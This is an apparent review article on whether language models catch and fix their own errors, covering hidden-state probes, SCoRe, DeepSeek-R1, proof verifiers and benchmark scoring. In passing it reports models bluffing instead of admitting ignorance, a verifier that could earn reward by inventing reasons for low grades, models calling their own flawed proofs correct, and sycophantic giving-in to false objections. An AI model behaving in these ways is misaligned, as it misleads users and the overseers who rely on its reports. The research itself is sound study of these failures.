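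A likely reason models don't correct their own mistakes is that they also predict when to stop. In Tsui's illustration, the model writes "The answer is 3." and then ends its turn. Developers fine-tune chat models mostly on example answers that contain no reversals. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in five ordinary fine-tuning collections, and the median answer in each had none. In two large collections of output from reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. A network trained on thousands of responses that stop once they have given an answer will assign a high probability to stopping there, whether the answer is right or wrong. Corrections of a user's mistakes, by contrast, are familiar from training.

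If the training examples cause the blind spot, different examples should reduce it. Tsui fine-tuned the small model Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning texts that included corrections. More than 98% of them had nothing to do with maths, yet the blind spot on the three tests fell by 76.0%. The blind spot is a ratio whose denominator is the model's accuracy when the error is in the user's message, and part of the fall came from that accuracy dropping, from 79.7% to 67.8% on the trivial questions and from 65.2% to 55.6% on school maths. But most of it came from the model getting better at correcting errors in its own reply, where its accuracy on school maths rose from 1.9% to 36.3%.

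Tsui also examined the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B and another small model, Qwen2.5-7B. A hidden state is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the network, and each layer recomputes it. Tsui calculated the average difference between the hidden states for an error in the model's reply and those for the same error in the user's message. Subtracting a multiple of this difference while the model processed its own reply made the hidden states passed to later layers resemble those for a user's error. On school maths, this raised Llama's accuracy from 1.9% to 31.4%, whereas a random change of the same size raised it to only 2.8%. The word "Wait" hardly shifted the hidden states in this direction, so it must work in some other way.

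All these tests started from a wrong answer, so they can't show how often "Wait" would talk a model out of a right one.

### Errors the model makes itself

The 64.5% also doesn't estimate how many everyday errors a model could catch. Tsui took errors that three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had made on their own and moved them into the user's message. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. Without the hardest maths problems, they did so in 10.5% to 12.5% of mathematical reasoning cases.

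Tsui treats this range as a lower bound on the errors that a model has the knowledge to catch. This is reasonable for detection, since a model may notice that something is wrong and still fail to find the right answer. But some of these successes may have been lucky second attempts, because the changed prompt lets the model try the problem again. For the other 90% or so, the test doesn't show whether the models lacked the knowledge or failed to use it.

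Tests with inserted errors and tests with natural errors give such different results because the errors fall on different problems. An experimenter can insert a mistake into the answer to any problem, including the many that the model would solve easily, while the model's own mistakes occur mostly on problems it finds hard. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a model has the knowledge to answer 900 of 1,000 questions but slips on 1% of those, and that it lacks the knowledge for the other 100 and gets 90 of them wrong. It makes 99 errors and could catch only the 9 slips, or 9%. If an experimenter inserted an error into each of the 1,000 answers, the same model could catch 900 of them, or 90%.

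Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic had already reported a related effect in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Models of every size they tested could more easily tell right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models than when they came from larger ones. They suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to the boundary of what it accepts as valid. A model only produces an answer if it gives that answer a fair probability.

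The invented example also implies that if training reduces slips faster than it fills gaps in knowledge, a better model will make fewer errors but be able to catch a smaller share of them. Li's "error depth hypothesis" is similar. DeepSeek, which was right 94% of the time, fixed 16.7% of its errors, while the two weaker models fixed 26.8% and 29.1%. Most of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, and most of DeepSeek's were misreadings or faulty logic. The idea is plausible, but this evidence is weak. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so its true correction rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, and the models themselves sorted the errors into types.

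### Signals of doubt inside the network

Even when a model can't produce the right answer, there may be signs that its answer is doubtful, for example in the probabilities it assigns. A model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a 70% probability are correct. Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions when the options were labelled with letters and the model only had to pick one. Changing the last option to "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration much worse.

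They then had models answer questions in their own words and judge whether those answers were true. Without examples in the prompt, the probabilities they gave were poorly calibrated and tended to be near 50%. With 20 worked examples, the probabilities became reasonably calibrated, and the answers that the largest model rated more than 50% likely to be true were right far more often than its answers overall. For short answers, showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped.

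Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a model can pick out its mistakes. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Researchers measure how well confidence separates the two with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

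In the same paper, models were trained to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. After the largest model was trained on trivia, its predictions scored 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.62 on school maths problems and 0.61 on a word-prediction task.

Researchers can also examine the model's hidden states instead of its words. They usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict from the hidden state whether the answer is right. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, compared probes with other methods on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They found the strongest signal at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. These are the AUC values for three of their ten question sets, with every method applied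 to the answer tokens.

| Model and questions | Asking the model if the answer is true | Lowest output score among the answer tokens | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trivia | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B, pronouns | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B, maths | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, trivia | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, pronouns | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B, maths | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

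The probe did best every time, but it had the advantage of being trained on answers to the same kind of question, labelled correct or incorrect. On a different kind of question, it rarely did better than the output scores. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have separate signals of correctness for different skills rather than one general signal.

One experiment tested whether a probe detects more than a question's difficulty by using it to choose among 30 sampled answers to the same question. On questions that the model usually got wrong but occasionally got right, or where it wavered between the right answer and a wrong one, the probe's choices were in some cases 30 to 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's usual answer. In the 27 × 4 example, a vote returns 98, but a good probe could pick out 108. This experiment is the best evidence that some of the model's knowledge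 goes unused, though the probe can only choose an answer that the model sometimes gives.

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) describes two ways models encode whether an answer is true. One depends on information flowing from the question to the answer, and the other uses only the generated answer. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) trained probes on the hidden states of models that write long chains of reasoning. The probes gave well-calibrated estimates of whether an intermediate answer was right. The models often kept re-checking right answers anyway, so stopping them when the probe was confident saved a good deal of computation.

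### Why the signal may not change the answer

It may seem odd that a network can contain a sign of its error and still output the error. A probe, however, is a separate piece of mathematics. In its simplest form, it multiplies each number in the hidden state *h* by a learned weight and adds up the results, giving a score of w · h. At the last layer, the model scores each possible next token *k* in a similar way, as u_k · h, with its own weights. If someone shifts *h* a little in the direction of *w*, the probe's score rises. The score of token *k* changes only in proportion to u_k · w. If that product is zero for every token, the signal is easy to read and has no effect on the output. (In earlier layers, later computation can still pick the signal up, so researchers have to intervene to find out.)

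Training leads the network to use a signal only if doing so lowers the loss or raises the reward. Orgad and colleagues suggest that mechanisms favouring likely text may override those favouring true text, because pretraining rewards predicting likely tokens. If people often write a popular misconception, predicting it lowers the loss.

The probe's best signal also comes too late to change the answer, because it is in the hidden state at the answer token, which exists only once that token is in the context. By then the software has already picked "98". The model can't delete it and can only write something after it, such as "Wait", which ordinary fine-tuning examples make unlikely.

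In at least one case, an internal signal controls what the model writes. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. They found weights associated with words such as "success" and "incorrect", and traced the checking to attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Switching off as few as three heads disabled the model's self-verification. They found similar components in the model they had started from and in DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model. Countdown is an especially favourable case because the solver only has to compare a result with the target in the prompt.

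### Rewards for guessing

A model that doubts its answer could say that it doesn't know, even if it can't find the right one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The disagreement between the dates showed that the model was guessing, which no single answer revealed.

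Part of their explanation concerns pretraining, and it supports the view that knowledge is missing. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't seen often enough. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about a fifth of birthday facts wrong. More generally, Kalai and colleagues treat the model as a judge that calls a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. They test this judge on a mixture of half true statements and half random errors, and prove that, roughly,

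rate of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged statements

The bound holds when the model is calibrated and there are many more ways to be wrong than right. Under these conditions, a model that can't tell valid statements from errors must also produce errors. The converse doesn't follow, so the theorem allows for errors that a model could have recognised. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that one-off details lead to unavoidable errors, while recurring regularities such as grammar do not.

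The other part concerns what happens after pretraining. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined were scored this way. If the model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and admitting ignorance earns nothing, so guessing scores better however small *p* is. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will favour models that bluff.

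Later training can also distort the probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that their models looked badly calibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences determine the reward. A single adjustment that made the probabilities less extreme largely fixed this. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse after it.

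OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a shorter account of the same research, gives an example in which accuracy scores hide a large difference in error rates. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini was right 24% of the time and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%, so o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy. But o4-mini got 75% of the questions wrong and declined to answer only 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and declined 52%. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. When gpt-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. It had little more knowledge of the facts, if any, but it was much better at declining to answer when it lacked that knowledge.

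Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in a test's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 3 points at a threshold of 75% and 9 points at 90%. They want this rule in the main benchmarks because a few special tests of honesty would have little effect while many other tests reward guessing.

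Measurements on the frontier models of 2026 are scarce, partly because outsiders can't do most of these experiments on them. Probing requires access to hidden states, and Tsui notes that most closed models don't let a programmer write the beginning of the reply. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, an October 2026 case study, instead relied on what six frontier models wrote when they had to judge an author's age. Their confidence was miscalibrated. The study also compared a model's explanation of its error with the same model's accuracy and confidence in separate sessions, and found that a model can explain convincingly why it went wrong and still go wrong again in the next conversation.

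## Has training on long reasoning made self-correction reliable?

If a model has the knowledge to fix an error and only lacks the habit of checking, training should be able to supply the habit. The obvious method, fine-tuning the model on examples in which a right answer follows a wrong one, barely worked when Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried it in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

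They had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve competition problems from the MATH dataset, then told it there might be an error and asked for a corrected solution. The table shows its percentage accuracy after different kinds of training. The last two columns give the share of all problems on which the answer changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
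|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Its own successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| The same, plus right answers left alone | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus right answers left alone | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCoRe (reinforcement learning) | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

When the training data contains only successful corrections, every first answer in it is wrong, so the model learns to change answers without learning when to. Adding examples of right answers left unchanged prevented most changes from right to wrong, but it also reduced the number of errors fixed, in one case to zero. Kumar and colleagues call this behaviour collapse, in which the model learns to give its best first answer and then leave it unchanged.

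They also found a distribution shift. The training examples contain the mistakes of the model that generated them, but the model makes different mistakes after training changes its weights. During fine-tuning on paired answers, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old first attempts but worse at correcting its own new ones.

Reinforcement learning avoids the shift because the model practises on the mistakes it currently makes, but it doesn't by itself prevent the collapse. On the training problems, a model can get the full reward by learning to correct itself, or by getting the answer right the first time and repeating it. In the researchers' first runs, both attempts became more accurate, but the gap between them didn't grow.

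Their method, SCoRe, therefore has two stages. In the first, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the model's first attempts close to those of the original model. That leaves plenty of errors to practise on. In the second stage, both attempts earn a reward, and a bonus depends on the change between them:

total reward = r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the size of the bonus. With α = 2, fixing a wrong answer scores 3, being right twice scores 2, being wrong twice scores 0, and changing a right answer to a wrong one scores −1. First attempts also improved, from 52.6% to 60.0%, so the model didn't learn to give wrong first answers in order to correct them, though this reward could in principle teach that.

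Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe training improved self-correction by 15.6 points, from a loss of 11.2 points between attempts to a gain of 4.4. Of those 15.6 points, 14.4 came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. On code, SCoRe did more to increase the number of wrong answers fixed. Gemini 1.0 Pro with SCoRe went from 52.4% to 64.6% between attempts on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and the training nearly doubled the share of tasks it fixed, from 7.9% to 15.2%.

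Ordinary reinforcement learning for a single attempt raised the same model's accuracy on MATH to 61.8%, 2.6 points below SCoRe's second attempt. Self-correction also made voting more effective. With 32 solutions per problem, voting over 32 separate attempts gained 7.4 points, while voting over 16 attempts with one correction each gained 10.5. Both Gemini models are now long out of date, and the researchers trained only one round of correction.

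### Backtracking from a reward for the answer

SCoRe needs a prompt that asks for a second attempt. A few months later, DeepSeek published R1-Zero, a model that went back over its work in the middle of an answer without being prompted. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) explains that the company gave R1-Zero no examples of how to reason. It took a model that had only been pretrained and rewarded it for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning between the required markers.

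For each question, the model generated 16 attempts, and the training algorithm compared each attempt's reward with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all 16 follow the required format. The correct attempts get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. The update makes every token in a correct attempt more likely and every token in a wrong attempt less likely. If attempts that contain "wait" and a fresh calculation are correct more often than the others, "wait" becomes more common, although nobody rewarded it directly.

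Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of reasoning grew much longer, and at one point it suddenly began using "wait" more often. In an example from that period, the model stops partway through squaring an equation, writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and starts over.

This reward doesn't distinguish useful checks from unnecessary ones. If the model reaches the right answer and then confirms it five times, the confirmations get the same positive advantage as the steps that solved the problem. The final DeepSeek-R1 was trained in further stages, partly to make its reasoning readable. DeepSeek also fine-tuned smaller models on its output, and many of the studies below use these "distilled" models.

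### How often a second look changes the answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how much of this checking achieves anything. They collected 3,427 chains of reasoning from each of eight models on five sets of maths problems. The models ranged from 7 to 685 billion parameters and included an updated DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B. Another language model then read each chain and noted every line that gave a candidate answer. Finding these lines only requires understanding what the question asks for, not solving it. People checked 426 of the extracted candidates and agreed with 94% of them.

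A program marked each candidate answer right or wrong. If a model working on 27 × 4 writes 98, then 108, then 108 again after another check, the chain contains one correction and one confirmation. In all eight models, over 90% of the steps from one candidate to the next left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first candidate made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones.

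The 90% figure understates how useful checking is, because most first candidates were right and a check can at best confirm a right answer. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Continuing past the first candidate therefore removed about a fifth of the errors (3.8 of 19.1 points), and more than half on MATH500, the easiest set. Some of the difference may come from the detector stopping the model too soon, but a fifth of the errors is a respectable share for a model working without outside help.

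Training on long reasoning makes models more accurate, so Kang and colleagues asked where the gain comes from. They took correct chains with more than six correct candidate answers and cut them after the first candidate, the second, and so on up to the sixth. The model that had written each chain then finished it from the cut. This produced six training sets of 28 million tokens each. Chains cut at the sixth candidate were longer, so that set covered half as many problems as the first.

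The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each set. Training on the longest chains gave accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on the shortest. Better first candidate answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and later corrections for 0.3. They suggest that a model learns more about solving problems from several routes to the same answer than from one.

In another experiment, Kang and colleagues varied the share of training chains in which the model corrected a wrong answer, from none to all of them. This made no clear difference, and the chance that a wrong candidate answer was followed by a right one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%. A year earlier, Kumar and colleagues had also found, using shorter examples, that showing a model corrections doesn't teach it to correct. Reinforcement learning did little better. In two models that Kang and colleagues compared before and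 after it, the accuracy of first candidate answers rose by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the gain from later checks rose by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *FoE* ("Forest of Errors"). They compared the first complete solution in a reasoning chain with the alternative solutions that followed it, for three distilled models and two Qwen3 models. After they excluded cases where both were right, 13.0% to 21.2% of the remaining cases went from a right first solution to a wrong later one, and 0.9% to 7.1% went from wrong to right. Among chains that began with a wrong solution, later solutions corrected between 1% and 8%. The share of right first solutions that were followed by wrong ones can't be calculated without the excluded cases, and it may be small.

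Kang and colleagues found a small net gain, while Jiang and colleagues found a net loss. The two studies may have measured different things, since a model that writes several solutions doesn't have to give the last one as its final answer.

The forest in the title describes how errors multiply, with one early mistake leading to others, which lead to more. When the researchers corrected only a later mistake, the early one kept producing new errors. Correcting the early mistake slowed this growth a great deal. They also inserted a remark into Qwen3-8B's reasoning that signalled an early error. During the first solution, the model corrected the error in 67.1% of cases. During later solutions, it usually either changed the wording but kept the faulty logic (64.2%) or didn't correct the error at all (31.1%).

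Models often check an answer again after settling on it. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, examined these checks in the original DeepSeek-R1 and in QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen team. DeepSeek-R1's checks fixed five wrong answers, all by correcting the formatting. QwQ's checks fixed none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

The researchers then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to fix a wrong answer, removed the reasoning that followed that answer, and gave the model instructions and examples for a more thorough review. The model had to look for the cause of the error, consider what it could have done differently, and change its approach. This fixed 43 of the 62 answers. The models could therefore solve many of these problems, but the experiment, like Tsui's tests, did not measure how many right answers the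 same instructions would spoil. It also had no control group in which the model simply tried again.

Chen and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on MiniMax-M2, a newer model, and found some improvement. Its answers were more often correct when it checked its work more, which had not been true of the older models. It still rarely analysed why an attempt had failed.

### Corrections before the first answer

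All these counts begin once the model has produced an answer. If it makes an error on the third line of its reasoning and fixes it on the fifth, Kang and colleagues record a correct first candidate and no correction. A first candidate can come after thousands of tokens of false starts. So some of the 7.7-point improvement in first candidates from reinforcement learning may be self-correction that the method can't detect.

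Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this earlier stage by planting an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of a model's reasoning and letting the model continue. Qwen3-4B recovered within its reasoning in 42.7% of school maths problems and 81.9% of harder ones. Three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, recovered in under 6% of the school problems.

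Yet in 55% to 78% of those problems, the distilled models still gave the right final answer. For example, their reasoning might end at $20, which was wrong, but they would then answer $18, which was right. Phan and colleagues believe that the models detect the error internally without mentioning it. To rule out simpler explanations, they tested the models on new problems that could not have been memorised, and in another test they hid the question so that the models saw only the corrupted reasoning. The effect persisted in both tests. However, as in Tsui's experiments with the word "Wait", the errors were planted and the models had the knowledge to fix them. When the models' own reasoning went wrong, the final answer was almost always wrong too.

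Some experimental models reason entirely in hidden states rather than in text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked which multiple-choice option such a model favoured at each step. In 32% of cases, the model settled on one option and later switched to another for good. Of these switches, 52% ended at the right answer, and accuracy was 34% higher in these cases than in the rest. The abandoned option was usually the one whose wording most resembled the question.

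When a model notices its mistake also matters in theory. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, with two options at each step and only one of them right. A model that guesses at every step has a one in 2²⁰ chance of success, or about one in a million. If it can identify its first wrong step after each failure and never repeats it, each failure settles one of the 20 steps, so it needs at most 21 attempts. This is much faster because knowing where it first went wrong rules out every path that begins the same way, while knowing only that the attempt failed rules out a single path.

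Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, prove a version of this for reflection that is often mistaken. In their model of the process, each time a reflection flags a step as wrong, the score of that step falls by a fixed amount η, which multiplies its odds by e^(−η). The number of attempts needed is then at most of the order of

nWm + (nW / pη) × log(1/γ) + (1/p²) × log(1/δ)

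when smaller logarithmic factors are left out. Here n is the number of steps and W the number of options at each. The model may have to repeat a mistake m times before it can recognise it, and after that it identifies the earliest wrong step with probability p. The probability of taking a right step is at least γ, and δ is the chance of failure that one is willing to accept. What matters is that n appears as a factor and not as an exponent, so twice as many steps take roughly twice as many attempts. For independent attempts, twice as many steps would turn one in a million into one in a trillion.

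The advantage disappears if reflection catches only late errors. Wolf and colleagues prove that if reflection flags only steps in the second half until it has eliminated them all, the chance of a right first step doesn't improve during the first 2^(n/2) attempts, or about a thousand in the 20-step example. Encouraging steps that seem right can also backfire, because they may be wrong.

The proof assumes that a model never resumes from a step it has already flagged. Wolf and colleagues found that current reasoning models do resume from such steps and go round in loops, which explains many of their failures. They also followed two small distilled models through AIME 2025 problems and estimated the chance of success at successive points in the reasoning. Most self-corrections hardly changed that chance, some lowered it, and a few raised it a lot. This fits the counts of Kang and colleagues.

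### Training a model to mark its own proofs

Rewarding a model for its final answer has another weakness, because the model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. In a proof, the reasoning itself has to be correct. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) found that models trained on final answers often declared their own flawed proofs correct. They set out to train a model that could judge proofs in ordinary language, without a formal proof checker.

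The researchers first trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and grade it. Mathematicians graded a collection of machine-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound but with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed), and the verifier received more reward the closer its grade came to theirs. But it could still get the full reward by giving a bad proof a low grade for invented reasons. So the researchers trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed problems existed and justified the grade. When they included its score in the reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's grades remained as accurate as before.

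Next they trained a model to write proofs, starting from the verifier's weights. At first, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. They therefore made it write an assessment after each proof and rewarded both:

reward = 0.76 × grade of the proof + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

The quality of the self-assessment depends on how close the model's grade is to the verifier's and on whether the problems it lists are real. A worthless proof gets a reward of 0 if the model grades it as perfect, and 0.24 if the model grades it as worthless and correctly explains why. A perfect proof gets 0.76 if the model grades it as worthless and 1 if the model grades it as perfect. Accurate self-assessment therefore raises the reward even when the proof fails, but the model gets the highest reward by finding and fixing the flaws before it finishes.

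Better proofs contain subtler errors, so the verifier also needed new training examples. The researchers had it assess each new proof many times and had the meta-verifier check the errors it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the assessments that gave the lowest grade, the proof got that grade. If it confirmed no errors, the proof got full marks. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic grades replaced human ones.

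For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 wrote 64 proofs and assessed each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs using the criticisms, stopping when one passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify the real errors in its proof, which models in the earlier studies rarely did.

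Requiring every check to pass makes sense when a single check often misses a flaw. If each check has a 30% chance of catching a certain flaw, independently of the others, all eight will miss it about 6% of the time. But if each check also rejects 5% of sound proofs, again independently, only 66% of sound proofs survive eight checks and 4% survive 64. The method therefore works only if the verifier very rarely rejects sound proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a verifier with 35 billion parameters, also trained with a meta-verifier, that accepts a proof only after eight favourable checks. It scored 82.1 on the benchmark's main measure, which balances missed errors against false alarms, and clearly beat GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting.

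In the most recent large test, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, 2026) entered a system based on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra in the 2026 IMO. Three versions of the model wrote 384 proofs of each problem, two of them checked every proof eight times each, and all three revised the best ones. The run used 2.31 billion tokens. Official graders gave the system 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal. It got full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two.

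Moshkov and colleagues largely copied DeepSeek's rewards but left out the one for self-assessment, which suggests that a system with a trained verifier can do well without rewarding the proof-writing model for honesty. Their verifier and a separate panel of AI models both gave the two failed proofs about two points more than the official graders did. The researchers call this a shared blind spot, but it is modest, since the verifier still gave the two proofs only about 4 of the 14 available points. If different models overlook the same flaw, though, their checks aren't independent, and adding more of them won't help as much as the sum above implies.

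Other groups have tried training small models to check themselves. According to *FABSVer* (2026), models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers are often overconfident in their own output, and the usual remedy is to train solving and checking together. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) instead trained small Qwen models only to check their own solutions. These models became about as good at solving maths problems as models trained to solve them, sometimes better, and used shorter reasoning.

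### Outside mathematics

Nearly all of this evidence comes from maths, where answers are easy to grade. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) tested eight models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, on a task with many acceptable answers but strict rules. The models had to supply new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Each new question had to have a similarly tempting wrong answer and could not copy an existing test question.

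Only 59 of the 256 questions written on the first attempt were valid. Three AI judges, which agreed only moderately with human graders, identified the failures. Each model then explained what had gone wrong, wrote itself advice and tried again. This raised the share of valid questions from 23% to 44%. But if every attempt had the same 23% chance of success, retrying the failures without any explanation or advice would have raised it to 41%. When a second attempt failed, it broke the same rule as the first in 85% of cases, often just after the model had explained that rule. The models marketed as reasoning models improved no more than the others.

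## What does a model do when someone or something else says it is wrong?

A message from outside can supply some of what a model's own review lacks. Someone who correctly says "that is wrong" reveals only that there is an error. Someone who says "7 × 4 is 28, not 18" also identifies the faulty step and gives most of the correction. A tool provides a result instead of an opinion. A calculator prints 108, a compiler rejects line 12 of a program, a unit test reports an input that produced the wrong output, and a proof checker lists what remains unproved. Such a result often contains less detail than a good explanation, but it doesn't depend on anyone's confidence.

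Telling a model only that its answer is wrong narrows down the right answer more for some questions than for others. If the objection is true, it settles a yes/no question and leaves three options on a four-option question, but for 27 × 4 it rules out only one number.

### Why a true objection looks like a false one

Suppose a model answers the same sum with 98 for one user and 108 for another, and both users reply "that is wrong". The reply becomes the same tokens in both contexts, so the words alone don't show which user is right. The model has to determine that from the question, the answer and what it can work out from them. If it doesn't redo the sum, it can only rely on patterns learned in training, such as apologising when a user objects.

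Always giving in to objections can make a model less accurate, even with users who catch most of its errors. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right. Users object to 80 of the 100 wrong answers and name the right one each time. They also object to 90 of the 900 right answers and name a wrong one. Only 80 of the 170 objections, or 47%, are valid. A model that always adopts the user's answer is therefore right after 47% of the objections, and its overall accuracy falls from 90% to 89%. A model that never gives in is right after the other 53%. To do better than both, a model has to distinguish valid objections from false ones.

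An objection is weaker evidence of an error when the model is more accurate. If the model got 990 questions right and users objected at the same rates, 8 objections would be valid and 99 would be false. The model that always gives in would do even worse if users didn't name an answer, because it would have to find the right one itself.

### How often models give in

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. In the FlipFlop experiment of 2023, Laban and colleagues had ten models answer questions from seven classification tasks and then challenged the answers, for example with "Are you sure?" According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026), the models changed 46% of their answers on average. Their accuracy tended to fall. Also in 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that five leading assistants admitted to mistakes they had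 not made when users pushed back. The researchers traced this partly to reinforcement learning from human feedback, because people, and the reward models trained on their judgements, sometimes preferred an agreeable wrong answer to a correct one. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too flattering and agreeable.

Researchers still dispute how much of the tendency comes from this later training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which giving in to challenges grew mainly when developers trained the models on human preferences. But it also cites a study in which models with 3 to 4 billion parameters that had only been pretrained dropped their answers about half the time after a bare challenge.

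Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, tested four newer models on 200 maths and reasoning questions. They followed each answer with "Are you sure?" and, in a separate run, with "You are wrong!" The table shows the number of questions.

| Model | Right at first | Right answers lost, "Are you sure?" | Right answers lost, "You are wrong!" | Wrong answers fixed, "Are you sure?" | Wrong answers fixed, "You are wrong!" |
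|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 93 | 10 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 14 | 7 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 30 | 6 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 14 | 12 | 18 |

When told that it was wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up 71% of its right answers and fixed 16% of its wrong ones. GPT-5.2 gave up more right answers after a mild question than after a flat contradiction. How these models rank depends on which of the two wordings is used.

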